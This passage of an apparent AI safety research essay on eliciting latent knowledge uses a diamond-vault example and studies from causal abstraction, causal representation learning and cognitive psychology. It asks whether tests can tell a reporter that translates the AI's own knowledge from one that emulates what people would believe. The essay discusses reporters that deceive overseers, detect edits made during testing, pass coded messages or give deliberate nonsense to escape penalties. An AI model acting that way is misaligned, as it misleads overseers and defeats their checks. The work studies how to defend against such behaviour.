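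But an oracle's coherent answers might not come from the model under study. According to *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), descriptions of activations often reflect the describing model's own knowledge of the world more than the target's. If an edit conveyed only the idea of a stolen diamond, an oracle could fill in an empty pedestal and a worried guard from general knowledge. Its answers would be coherent for much the same reason as those of the reporter with the coded message, even if the oracle had never been rewarded for deception.

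*MechELK* (2026) nudges the model's state a small distance in either direction along a candidate feature and measures how much the probability of the correct answer changes. If the change is large enough, the method counts the feature as genuine knowledge. This tests whether the feature affects the computation, but somebody has to know the correct answer first, so the test can't be applied directly where people are mistaken.

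Demski's procedure also relies on the reporter not detecting that anyone has changed the state. Some language models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) inserted concepts into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked the model whether it detected them. It reported an insertion 0.3 percent of the time by default, but 39.9 percent after reading a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, with few extra false alarms.

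Light additional training can raise the figure much further. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which trained models detected changes with up to 95.5 percent accuracy and named the inserted concept 71.2 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The models hadn't encountered these concepts in that training. A reporter examines another model's activations instead of its own, but if it could learn the same skill, it could tell from the edit itself what the tester had asked for, without needing a coded message.

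## Restrictions on the map that could exclude emulation

Demski's procedure still needed a pairing of interventions that didn't come from the reporter. Restricting the form of the map might remove that need. If translating maps were the only ones that both satisfied the restriction and commuted, testers could let each map define its own pairing.

Three maps from the small vault serve as test cases. All three take the picture, V, from the screen, V'. For the diamond, the translating map reads D', the relocated map reads the camera signal, S', and the original emulating map reads V' again.

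### A separate cell for each concept

Constructive abstraction requires the map to compute each high-level variable from its own separate cell of low-level variables. This rule excludes the original emulating map. It should also make emulation harder in general, because emulating maps infer every high-level variable from the same observations.

A map that uses redundant observations can satisfy the rule and still fail to commute. Suppose the left and right halves of the screen each show part of the diamond, and a map reads D from the left half and V from the right half, so that each variable has its own cell. Under this map, blanking the left half counts as removing the diamond, but the right half still shows one, whereas in person A's model V always follows D. The cell for D therefore has to affect the cell for V. The relocated map passes because the camera signal affects the picture, so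 the rule moves emulation one step back from the screen but doesn't exclude it.

A stricter version would let each answer depend only on a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center considered this in its review of contest entries, hoping that such a set might correspond to a fixed region of space and time in the AI's simulation. In the vault example, S' is as small and as fixed as D', so the stricter rule excludes nothing more. It could even exclude the translating map if the predictor stores facts in whichever variables are free.

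*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) provides some evidence that fixed cells can be wrong for a real network. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. In each layer they looked for 256 fixed directions in the activations that held one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total. Up to layer 4 they could locate each number separately, and by layer 11 they could locate only the total. In the layers between, every candidate except the total fitted only part of the time. They conclude that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, and they describe it better by switching between several simple models according to the input. A translating map for such a network would also have to use different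 cells for different inputs.

### Variables computed before the picture

Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising a reporter for reading variables that the predictor computes late. The predictor should compute the diamond's location before it computes the predicted picture, which comes last. The penalty is the total computation needed to produce the variables that the reporter reads. A further penalty covers the reporter's own computation, since otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat the predictor's computation itself.

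If the small vault's program computes D', H', S' and V' in that order, the translating map needs one variable, the relocated map three and the original emulating map four. The relocated map could need fewer if it computed the signal itself and checked H' only when D' is 0, but it would still need 1.1 variables on average. The penalty therefore favours translation over both rivals, which the rule about separate cells did not.

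In the counterexample from Christiano and colleagues, a competent robber first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. Once the predictor has inferred what happened to the camera, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe becomes clear only later. The Alignment Research Center's general point is that what a person will believe may depend on fewer variables than what is true.

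For example, suppose the predictor establishes the camera's condition after 100 variables and the diamond's fate after 1,000. A translating reporter always needs 1,000 variables. An emulating reporter can answer "present" after 100 if somebody has hacked the camera, and otherwise needs all 1,000. If the camera is hacked in one case in a hundred, it needs 991 on average. Training can reward this shortcut even when every label is correct, because the early answer is right in cases where the robber hacks the camera and then gives up. If no training case includes a hacked camera, the shortcut doesn't reduce the number of variables needed in training.

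The penalty also relies on the predictor working forwards from the diamond to the picture. If the predictor instead infers the diamond's location from earlier footage, it has the footage first, so reading the footage incurs a smaller penalty than reading the location.

Some contest entries tried to detect dependence on the picture more directly. One idea was to train a second network to reconstruct the observations from the variables the reporter reads, and to penalise the reporter if that network succeeds. This hardly helps in the small vault, because D' alone predicts the screen correctly in 99.9 percent of cases. Another idea was to give each reporter a random selection of the predictor's variables, hoping that some selections would allow translation but not emulation. If we keep each of the vault's four variables with probability one half, only the selection containing D' alone has this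 property, and it comes up one time in 16. In a realistic predictor, the diamond might depend on many more variables than the picture does. Almost any selection large enough to locate the diamond would then also suffice to predict what people will see.

### Simple, linear and continuous maps

Nobody knows whether translation or emulation is simpler for a realistic pair of models, so a preference for short maps could favour either. Christiano and colleagues think a limit on computing time is more promising. An emulating reporter must carry out a person's whole inference to answer even one question, while a translating reporter can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. This saving might grow as the AI does. But the inferences a person makes in training cases may be easy, which would make the saving small. Including practically impossible inferences, such as reading an encrypted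 message without the key, wouldn't help, because a translating reporter would fail at those too. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a cleverly chosen set of cases could give translation a lasting advantage in speed.

They also considered penalising reporters that work with many different predictors, since an emulating reporter works with any predictor that stores its footage in the expected place, while a translating reporter depends on the details of one predictor. But an emulating reporter could escape the penalty by checking that it has the right predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check takes little computation if the predictor has a short description, as a model built on a few physical laws might.

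Another way to use simplicity is to train a series of reporters for increasingly capable predictors, and to penalise only the change from one reporter to the next. Translation may well be simplest for a weak predictor, and small updates might preserve it. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that begins to use a second, quite different way of modelling the world. Translating the new model requires a large addition to the reporter, even while the predictor gives that model little weight. Emulating a person for that part of the predictor's modelling may be a smaller change, which would produce a reporter that sometimes translates and sometimes emulates.

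A linear map has much less freedom than the flexible maps of Sutter and colleagues to construct a variable the AI doesn't have. But it can still read the wrong variable, because reading D', S' or V' is as linear as reading the right one.

A strict linearity rule can favour the wrong map. In the larger vault, where the screen can also freeze, the translating map sets K = max(H', F'), while the relocated map sets K = F'. For variables that are 0 or 1, max(H', F') equals H' + F' − H'F', which is not linear. A linear map could match it except when the camera is hacked and the screen is frozen at once, which happens one time in 10,000. Adding a threshold would fix this case, but other human concepts may need more than a threshold.

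Sam Marks won a contest prize for proposing that reporters be continuous. The reasoning resembles Christiano's point about clumsy and perfect hacks. If a robber puts a false picture in front of the camera a little faster on each attempt, an emulating reporter abruptly changes its answer once the robber is fast enough to do it between two frames, while a translating reporter does not. A penalty for large changes in the answer when the predictor's state changes only slightly would therefore count against emulation.

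The predictor's states, however, may not be arranged like this. If the predictor stores sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but greatly changes what the state represents. In the world itself, a slight difference in a ball's momentum may also put it somewhere quite different a few seconds later. In the small vault, the penalty disfavors the translating map. When the camera is hacked, removing the diamond changes only one of the four variables but reverses the translating map's answer. The emulating maps change their answers only between states that differ in at least three variables.

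### Recovering the variables before labelling them

Somebody first has to find variables like D' and S' in a neural network. Causal representation learning studies how to recover such hidden causal variables from the data they generate, such as images. If data alone could identify the AI's variables, human judgements would be used only to name them afterwards and could not influence what the variables were.

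Many sets of hidden variables can explain a single data set equally well, but interventions narrow the choice. *Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that a polynomial function turns the hidden variables into observations, and that no two hidden states give the same observation. A learner that can reconstruct the observations with a polynomial of the same degree then recovers linear mixtures of the hidden variables. Suppose an intervention fixes one hidden variable, z, in a second data set. The learner looks for a mixture that is constant in that data set. Any mixture containing another variable would vary with it, so the constant one must be a·z + b for some numbers a and b. The learner doesn't need to know which variable the intervention fixed, or at what value.

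In simulations with six or ten hidden variables, the average correlation between recovered and true variables was 60 to 80 percent before Ahuja and colleagues used the interventions, and 95 to 100 percent after they used one intervention per variable. Correlations were lower for images of two balls whose coordinates were the hidden variables, at 33 to 43 percent with one intervention per coordinate and 81 to 88 percent with nine.

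The polynomial assumption is not essential. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) allows any smooth, invertible function from hidden variables to observations, and any smooth mechanisms among the hidden variables. For two variables, it requires observational data and one perfect intervention on each variable, which cuts that variable off from all its causes. It also assumes that the mechanisms before and after the interventions are not finely tuned to each other. For any larger known number of variables, it requires two different perfect interventions on each, and the learner has to know which data sets share a target. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target is equivalent to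 knowing all the targets, except for the variables' names.

Far fewer interventions can be enough when everything is linear. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) allows each intervention to fix several unknown variables at once. For every pair of variables, some intervention must fix the first but not the second, and another must do the reverse. Thirteen well-chosen interventions can meet this condition for 1,000 variables, whereas single-variable interventions would need about 1,000. The paper also assumes that background noise changes between data sets by a different proportion for each variable.

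Soft interventions, which change a variable's mechanism without cutting off its causes, are weaker and recover less. According to *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025), one soft intervention per variable recovers each variable only up to a linear mixture with its ancestors, the variables that directly or indirectly affect it. In a linear version of the vault, the diamond has no ancestors and would be recovered unmixed, but the recovered signal could contain some of the diamond and some of the hack.

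### What these theorems would give a tester

The theorems don't hold for camera footage, because tampering can make two hidden states give the same footage. A tester would have to apply them to the predictor's activations, which may well differ even when the footage is the same. None of the theorems strictly covers the small vault, since they concern continuous variables.

Their assumptions also mean that the data must again include tampering. Suppose testers remove the diamond in one data set but nobody hacks the camera. D', S' and V' are then all 0 throughout, and a learner looking for a constant cannot single out D'. Ahuja and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the other variables still vary freely when somebody fixes one of them. In the vault, that requires cases in which the diamond is gone and the signal still shows it. The assumption also fails if some kind of tampering never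 occurs in the data.

Even if every assumption holds, the recovered variables are unlabelled. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that interventional data can never remove this ambiguity, because a relabelled and rescaled set of variables can always produce the same data under interventions on equally few variables. The causal graph sometimes narrows down the labels, but when two variables both cause a third and nothing else, the graph can't distinguish them. Person B's model has this structure, since D and K both cause V. Knowing that diamonds are usually present and hacks are rare would show which is which.

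Naming the variables by comparing them with human judgements would reintroduce emulation, because S' and V' match the answers of the person at the screen better than D' does.

Recovering the variables would still make the tester's job much easier, because the tester would choose among a few candidates instead of all possible functions of the AI's state. Staging a single theft behind a hacked camera would show which candidate represents the diamond. Recovery would also rule out maps that read the diamond during ten kinds of hack and the screen during ninety others, because that mixture is not one of the recovered variables. But recovery requires an AI whose activations meet the theorems' conditions, and nobody has established that a large network's activations do.

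### Blocks that keep their meaning

A concept may be spread across several of a network's variables. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes recovering each variable separately from recovering only blocks of variables, which leaves the arrangement within each block unknown. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, ask whether this uncertainty matters for causal abstraction.

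They assume that the two causal models are deterministic and that a constructive abstraction is already available, in which each human concept has its own block of variables in the fine model. They then consider every reversible way of rewriting the fine model's variables. Rewriting each block separately and then moving variables to new positions preserves every such abstraction, provided the record of which block belongs to which concept is updated to match. Any rewriting that mixes blocks breaks at least one abstraction, though it may preserve others.

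Their example of a harmful rewriting also applies to the vault. The rewriting replaces D' with a variable Y' that is 1 when exactly one of D' and H' is 1, and keeps H' as it is. No information is lost, but reading the diamond now requires both Y' and H'. Setting D' to 0 now means copying H' into Y' rather than setting a variable to a fixed value. The two models still agree under the rewritten interventions, but the diamond and the hack no longer have separate cells.

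Zaghw and colleagues tested a practical version on small autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it. The data came from two pairs of hidden factors, and each network had two blocks of two variables. They trained a reference network and ten others, and of those ten they kept the four that reconstructed the data accurately enough. They changed one concept by editing a block in the reference network, then transferred the edit to the other four. Measured against the exactly correct outputs, the normalised squared error was at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for ordinary reconstruction.

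This could let testers carry a map they trust from one trained AI to another. But by the theorem, every constructive abstraction is preserved, including the relocated map. The experiment used known values of the concepts to determine how to read the reference network's blocks. In the vault, those values would be the true state of the diamond, which people don't always know.

### Finding a coarse model without supervision

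In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) try to learn the coarse model from the fine one instead of asking a person to propose it. They assume that the fine variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors, as many neurons might contribute to one concept that affects many other neurons. They prove that a causal model over these factors is an abstraction of the fine model for every distribution over the background inputs.

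For the factors to be unique, each needs two anchors: a fine variable that feeds only that factor, and a fine variable that only that factor affects. The connections are then unique up to renaming the factors. The factors' values are determined only up to a reversible recoding, or up to shift and scale if each factor is a linear function of the fine variables that feed it. This condition is weaker than constructive abstraction because most fine variables may belong to several factors.

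On simulated systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, the average correlation with the true factors was 0.83 when at least some of the mechanisms were linear. It fell to 0.63 when none were, though a measure that allows for recoding gave 0.70 to 0.79. Saulus and colleagues also trained five small networks to recognise numbers divisible by 6, and looked for three factors among their 96 neurons. On the same kind of measure, the factors scored 0.72 against relevant concepts, such as divisibility by 2 and by 3, and 0.07 against irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. They captured divisibility by 2 clearly, but divisibility by 3 much less clearly. The user must specify how many factors the method should find.

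This method could find the wrong factor in the vault. Suppose a predictor has some neurons for the diamond and some for the hack, and all of them affect only the pixels of the predicted picture. Their whole effect on the pixels passes through max(D', H'), so a single factor, the camera signal, is enough to capture it. When the camera is hacked, the diamond's location doesn't affect the picture, so a summary of what affects the picture can leave it out.

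The result changes if the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale that only the diamond affects and an access log that only the hack affects. Each cause then has its own anchor after the factor as well as before it, so the method should find the diamond and the hack as two factors. Unlike the camera added earlier, these forecasts help to tell the maps apart, because the AI's model can predict the scale and the log better if it keeps the two causes separate. This works only while nobody tampers with the scale or the log.

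### The restrictions in combination

The table applies each restriction to the three maps in the small vault. For linearity, it adds the screen that can freeze.

| Restriction | Original emulating map (D from V') | Relocated map (D from S') | Translating map (D from D') |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cells, and the map must commute | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Penalty on late variables | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
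| Strict linearity | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded if K covers both hacks and freezes |
| Penalty for abrupt changes | Small | Small | Larger |
| Recovery from interventional data | V' is a candidate | S' is a candidate | D' is a candidate |

Together, requiring separate cells and penalising late variables would select the translating map here. Under person B's model, separate cells also exclude the shortcut in the robber example when K comes from H', because the shortcut uses H' to answer the question about the diamond. But once the screen can freeze, a map can set D = max(D', H') and K = F'. This map has separate cells, commutes with every intervention on them, and can still stop early when it detects a hack. To exclude it, someone must specify that hacking the camera counts as tampering rather than as putting a diamond in the vault.

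## What must be known about the human model's mechanisms

Calling a hack "tampering" assumes that, in the human model, the picture has some cause other than the diamond. The argument against emulation assumed that testers know such mechanisms, and that the mechanisms are accurate enough for the translating map to pass. Person A believes that V = D, so A's model is not accurate enough, and with it the criterion favors the wrong map.

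### A false belief about the camera

The translating map contradicts A's model whenever the diamond is gone and the camera is hacked. If a tester removes the diamond, do(D'=0), without intervening on the camera, the map fails to commute in the 1 percent of cases where the camera is hacked. The relocated map, which reads D from the camera signal, passes because under it do(S'=0) corresponds to removing the diamond, and clearing the signal always empties the screen.

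This happens because the criterion checks whether the values a map returns satisfy the human mechanisms. A has only one mechanism, and it describes the diamond as whatever the picture always matches. The camera signal fits that description perfectly, and nothing on the pedestal does. The more a person trusts a sensor, the closer the best-fitting variable lies to that sensor. Emulating maps have a general advantage because they fill in the human variables by applying the person's mechanisms to the observations, so their answers tend to satisfy those mechanisms whether or not the mechanisms are true.

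An independent pairing only partly solves this. If do(D'=0) must count as removing the diamond for both maps, then in the same 1 percent of cases the relocated map returns D = 1 and V = 1, where A gives 0 for both. Both maps now fail equally often, but in each failed case the translating map gets one value wrong and the relocated map gets two. The test therefore favors the translating map only if the tester counts wrong values rather than failed cases.

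### A known cause and a second effect

People usually know more about diamonds than the fact that cameras show them. Suppose A also believes that the diamond is absent exactly when somebody has stolen it. A's model gains a variable T for theft, with D = 1 − T. The fine model gains a variable T', which is 1 with probability 0.1, with D' = 1 − T'. Assume that both maps read T from T', perhaps because the testers stage the thefts themselves.

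Now the testers stage a theft, do(T'=1). A expects no diamond in the vault and none on the screen. When the camera is hacked, the translating map returns a theft, no diamond in the vault and a diamond on the screen. This breaks A's rule V = D, implying that A is wrong about cameras. In the same case, the relocated map returns a theft, a diamond in the vault and a diamond on the screen. This breaks the rule D = 1 − T, implying that A is wrong about thieves. Each map breaks one of A's rules in 1 percent of cases.

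A second effect of the diamond helps far more. If we put a scale under the pedestal, its reading W' is 1 when the diamond is on it and 0 otherwise, so W' = D'. A knows about the scale and believes that W = D. Under the relocated map, do(S'=0) still corresponds to removing the diamond, so A's model predicts an empty screen and an empty scale. But clearing the camera signal doesn't move the diamond, and the scale still registers it in 90 percent of cases. The translating map still errs in only 1 percent of cases, because do(D'=0) empties the scale every time and the screen 99 times in 100.

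An emulating map can recover if it is allowed to use more of the sensors. Let R' be the scale's internal signal, before the reading is displayed, and let the map use S' and R' together as its cell for the diamond. Removing the diamond then means setting both signals to 0, which clears both displays. If a single hack falsifies both signals, they always agree, and the map commutes under every intervention that sets them to the same value. Only an intervention on a known cause outside the sensors, such as a theft, can reveal the map's error. When testers stage a theft while the hack is active, the map returns "present" although a theft removes the diamond in A's model, so the map again errs in 1 percent of cases.

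The table gives each map's largest error rate over the allowed interventions. An error is any mismatch with the human model, and each map uses its own pairing for the diamond. In the last row, A has a true belief about the camera.

| What the person believes | Translating map | Emulating map |
|---|---|---|
| V = D | 0.01 | 0 (reads S') |
| V = D, and theft removes the diamond | 0.01 | 0.01 (reads S') |
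| V = D and W = D, with an honest scale | 0.01 | 0.9 (reads S') |
| V = D and W = D, with one hack reaching both sensors | 0.01 | 0 (reads S' and R') |
| The same, and theft removes the diamond | 0.01 | 0.01 (reads S' and R') |
| The screen falsely shows a diamond in 1 percent of absences, and theft removes the diamond | 0 | 0.01 (reads S') |

### How accurate the belief about the camera has to be

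The person in the last row only has to allow for unexplained faults at the right rate, and needs no concept of hacking. Suppose the person thinks that when the diamond is gone, the screen still shows one with probability b. After do(D'=0), the actual probability is 0.01, so the translating map is off by the difference between b and 0.01. After do(S'=0), the screen never shows a diamond, so the relocated map is off by b. If nothing is known about theft, the translating map therefore fits better only if b is above 0.005, meaning the person expects more than half as many faults as really occur.

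In the larger vault, where the screen can also freeze, the relocated map produces some faults too. The screen falsely shows a diamond in 1.99 percent of cases after do(D'=0) and in 1 percent after do(S'=0). A person who puts the rate below about 1.5 percent would favour the relocated map. Probably few people have beliefs about cameras that are precise enough to settle this.

If the person knows about theft, their estimate of the fault rate can be less accurate. In the small vault, any estimate above zero then favours the translating map, because the relocated map also breaks the rule that thefts remove diamonds. In the larger vault, the estimate must still be above about 1 percent. With an accurate scale, the exact rate hardly matters, because the relocated map fails in 90 percent of cases whatever the person thinks about faulty screens.

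For the criterion to choose translation in these examples, testers need three kinds of knowledge about the person:

- The graph around the concept. They need a cause of the diamond's presence or absence that lies outside the sensors, or a second effect that doesn't pass through the same sensor. They also need to know which fine variable that cause or effect corresponds to.
- The sensor mechanism, including its failures. For the translating map to pass exactly, the person must have the failure rate right.
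- Which mistakes the person would regard as mistakes. Under A's original beliefs about cameras and theft, one map makes A wrong about cameras and the other makes A wrong about thieves. Testers have to know which belief A would give up.

### Tolerating a small mismatch

No real person's model is exact, so a tester might use approximate abstraction and accept any map whose error is small enough. Beckers and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of El Niño that compresses winds and sea temperatures across the equatorial Pacific into two variables. The model predicts the effect of changing the winds only roughly, but a researcher can measure the error.

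The measurement depends on a distance between states, and Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of distance to the user. A researcher who doesn't care about one variable can give it a weight of zero. In the vault, a tester who suspects that A is wrong about cameras could give the picture a weight of zero. With theft in the model, the translating map's error then falls to 0 while the relocated map's stays at 0.01. This works, but the tester has to know beforehand which of A's beliefs to distrust. Giving the diamond a weight of zero instead of the picture would produce a tie.

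The tester also has to choose how much rare cases count. For models without probabilities, the distance takes the worst case over background inputs as well as interventions, so one hacked camera is enough to give the translating map the maximum error under A's original model. The error rates in the table avoid this because they are averages. Another measure is the chance that a discrepancy exceeds some threshold. Beckers and colleagues also allow a tester to weight the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention by how likely they are, so that someone who sets a room to 70°F need not worry about a heater that scorches one corner and freezes the rest. With this weighting, as with the mixtures of Xia and Bareinboim, hidden thefts would barely count.

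A more basic difficulty is that in the vault the map and the human model are both in doubt, so a mismatch of 0.01 could come from either. A climate scientist, by contrast, can usually trust the map from wind measurements to the coarse wind variable and attribute the mismatch to the coarse model. Beckers and colleagues prove that if each coarse variable has its own cell, the mismatch can also always be attributed to the fine model, because some other fine model with the same variables would make the abstraction exact. For the translating map under A's original model, that other fine model would describe a vault whose camera nobody can hack. We therefore can't tell from the size of the mismatch whether the map, the human model or the fine model is wrong.

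### Averaging over human causal models

The predictor may have better causal beliefs than people do, so Demski proposed averaging the penalty over the causal models that people consider possible. According to *ELK Thought Dump*, a reporter whose story fits only improbable causal hypotheses is probably bad.

In the small vault, suppose a person assigns probability p to the hypothesis that the camera fails at the true rate of 1 percent, and probability 1 − p to the hypothesis that it never fails. The translating map has an error of 0 under the first hypothesis and 0.01 under the second, for an average of 0.01 × (1 − p). The relocated map has an error of 0.01 under the first and 0 under the second, for an average of 0.01 × p. Averaging therefore favours translation only if p is greater than 0.5, meaning the person thinks the camera is probably fallible.

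If both hypotheses include theft, the relocated map errs by 0.01 under each, and translation does better for any p above 0. Averaging works much better when people are unsure about the sensor but agree on something else that is relevant to the diamond.

The form of the penalty also matters. A tester might penalise a story by the logarithm of its improbability. If the camera is hypothesised to be perfect, a missing diamond that still appears on the screen has zero probability, so the penalty for that report is infinite, and so is any average penalty that includes it. The tester could avoid this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. With p = 0.5, the report then has a probability of 0.0005, which is low but doesn't rule it out.

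No form of averaging helps with a mechanism nobody has thought of. If every hypothesis assumes a perfect camera, the average does too. The person needn't imagine the particular hack, but some hypothesis has to allow for unexplained faults.

### Separating the concept from the mistakes

A result about human preferences suggests that testers cannot learn which beliefs are mistakes just by watching what people say and do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and tries to recover R.

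For any policy π and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π, because a planner may ignore its input and always return π. Even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation therefore learns nothing about what the person wants, unless the observer assumes something about the planner.

One would expect a preference for simple explanations to remove such absurd pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it doesn't. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Three degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

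- a person who wants nothing and follows π regardless;
- a person who is perfectly rational and wants exactly to do whatever π does;
- a person who wants the opposite and is perfectly irrational.

Once a program has π, it needs only a few extra instructions to produce each of these pairs. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the true pair also gives a false pair of about the same complexity.

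They argue less formally that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to include, for instance, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for wine and for chocolate. It also includes many judgements about what counts as a bias, and people disagree about these with one another and sometimes with themselves.

Much the same seems to hold for concepts and factual mistakes. When the person at the screen answers "present" during a hacked theft, they may be talking about the diamond and be wrong about the camera. Or they may use "diamond" to mean whatever the camera sends, and be right. Both accounts predict the same answers, and the one in which the person is never wrong is probably simpler. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this with physics, where it doesn't matter which of two theories we use if their predictions are identical.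 Two sets of preferences can predict the same behaviour and still differ in what they recommend. Similarly, what an honest AI should say in a hacked theft depends on which account of "diamond" is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's preferences and irrationality, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Testers could supply such assumptions explicitly. For the vault, they could assume that when somebody learns that a camera was hacked, their revised answer about the diamond should be used instead of their first. This seems much less contentious than most assumptions about values, but it is still an assumption about the person that the AI's model doesn't provide.

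### When the mistakes are known

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) ask what could be inferred if someone had a model of the evaluator's mistaken beliefs. They represent each course of events by a list of features, such as how scary a story is or whether a piece of code is valid. A function λ gives the true strength of each feature, and a function ε gives the strength the evaluator believes it has after seeing an observation. The evaluator gives each feature a fixed value, and the evaluator's score is the sum of these values, each weighted by its feature's believed strength.

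If λ and ε are known, each score gives a linear equation in the unknown values. These equations determine the true worth of every course of events if the evaluator's beliefs, taken together, cover every possible combination of features. The evaluator doesn't have to be right every time.

In one example, an evaluator of computer code cares about four features: security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece of code is valid but has a security flaw that the evaluator misses, so the believed features are (0, 0, 0, 1) and the true ones are (1, 0, 0, 1). If the evaluator notices no security flaws in the other code either, the scores contain no information about flaws and are compatible even with an evaluator who likes flaws.

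Suppose the evaluator also scores a second piece of code and does notice a flaw in it, so the believed features are (1, 0, 0, 1). Subtracting the first score from the second gives exactly the value the evaluator puts on a flaw. We can then correct the first score, even though the evaluator never finds out about that mistake.

The correction depends on knowing that the evaluator missed the first flaw. Suppose we had only the first piece and three flawless ones, and wrongly assumed that the evaluator had noticed everything. The flawless pieces fix the values of the other three features, so the score for the first piece would imply that a flaw has a value of 0, meaning that the evaluator doesn't mind security flaws. The relocated map rests on the same kind of error, since it treats a failure to notice as a fact about what the person means.

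Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's true features and beliefs, so they require only a belief model that covers the person's true one. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of values and scores that the other can. A covering model that leaves no ambiguity is as good as the true one. A sufficient condition for covering is that some linear function, even if nobody knows it, translates the covering model's features into the person's, for both true and believed strengths.

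They propose using a capable AI model's internal features for λ. For ε, they suggest the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator, a version fine-tuned for that purpose, or an earlier, less capable checkpoint. They call constructing ε their "most precarious assumption". An AI told to think like a person may change what it writes without changing its internal features in the right way, and an early checkpoint may have different blind spots from a human evaluator.

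Their method infers what people value and doesn't test whether a map commutes, but it suggests what a tester could hope to learn. If people sometimes notice camera tampering, testers can compare the cases people noticed with the cases they missed. Testers can't make this comparison for a kind of tampering that nobody has ever noticed and that resembles nothing else in the human model.

### Asking people how things work

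Researchers can also ask people for their causal models directly. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of doing this with household objects. Participants saw a labelled diagram and a table of each part's function. One group answered questions about imagined removals, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still generate light if somebody removed the outlet. The other group drew arrows between the parts on a screen. The researchers compared both sets of answers with a graph they had agreed on among themselves and checked against expert sources.

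The first experiment used four lamps and had 195 participants after exclusions. Questions about removal recovered 75 percent of the true links and added 18 percent of the possible false ones, while drawing recovered 54 percent and added 12 percent. Results varied widely between objects. The questions recovered 91 percent of the true links for a flashlight but only 61 percent for a kerosene lamp, where they also added 30 percent of the possible false ones.

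The second experiment used ten objects, most of them more complex, including a bicycle and a toilet. After exclusions, there were 233 participants, who each saw three objects. The questions recovered 54 percent of the true links and drawing recovered 29 percent. Their false-link rates were 23 and 9 percent, respectively. A measure that corrects for a general tendency to report links also favoured the questions, but the advantage was statistically clear for only three of the ten objects.

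Imagined interventions worked better, which is encouraging because the interventional criterion depends on people's expectations about interventions. But these participants had a diagram and had to report only whether a link existed, not how strong it was or how several causes combined. A model of the vault would also need the rule that a hacked camera always shows a diamond. The number of questions grows with the square of the number of parts, which is manageable for a lamp but not for everything a person knows about vaults.

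The experiments measured whether the links people reported were true of the object, but a tester needs to know whether they match what the person believes. A false link could accurately report a false belief. However, in the second experiment people reported an average of 8.4 links per object when drawing and 21.8 when answering the questions. Tatlidil and colleagues infer that people don't necessarily store a fixed model and may construct one in response to how they are asked. In that case "the human model" partly depends on the tester's method, and a map might pass with one method and fail with another.

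### How human judgements depart from causal networks

People's judgements don't quite follow a causal network even when experimenters tell them exactly which links to assume. Two regular departures involve causal structures that appear in the vault.

In person B's model, the diamond and the tampering are two independent causes of one picture. If the screen shows a diamond and B then learns that somebody has tampered with the camera, B should become less sure that the diamond is there, an effect psychologists call explaining away. The probability should fall from 0.9989 to 0.9, or to 0.5 if diamonds were present only half the time.

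Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, reuse data from 48 New York University undergraduates who answered 11 kinds of question about two causes of a shared effect. The students learned, for example, that two economic conditions could each bring about a third. They were only about 10 percentage points more confident in one cause when the other was absent than when it was present. The experiment did not specify how often the causes occur, so no single answer is correct. But Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, reports that in an earlier study explaining away (lower confidence in one cause when the other is present) was substantially weaker than in the causal network that best fitted each participant's answers.

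The second departure concerns a common cause, such as a diamond that affects both a camera and a scale. If the two sensors fail independently, then once we know whether the diamond is there, we should learn nothing more about the picture from the scale. This is an instance of the Markov condition. *Models of Variability in Probabilistic Causal Judgments* gives an example in which each effect has an 80 percent chance of occurring when the cause is present. The correct probability of one effect is then 80 percent whether the other effect has occurred, has not occurred or is unknown.

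People tend to give a higher answer when the other effect has occurred, and more than a dozen studies have found violations of this kind. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* lists overly conservative inference as a third regular error, besides violating the Markov condition and failing to explain away.

These errors make it hard to recover a person's mechanisms from their judgements. Suppose somebody knows that the diamond is gone, sees that the scale still registers it, and concludes that the screen probably shows it too. This inference may be the usual violation of the Markov condition. But if one hack can affect both sensors, the conclusion is correct, and the person may know that. A tester who fits a causal network to such judgements can't tell from them alone whether to include a shared fault. In the table above, whether an emulating map could pass depended on that fault.

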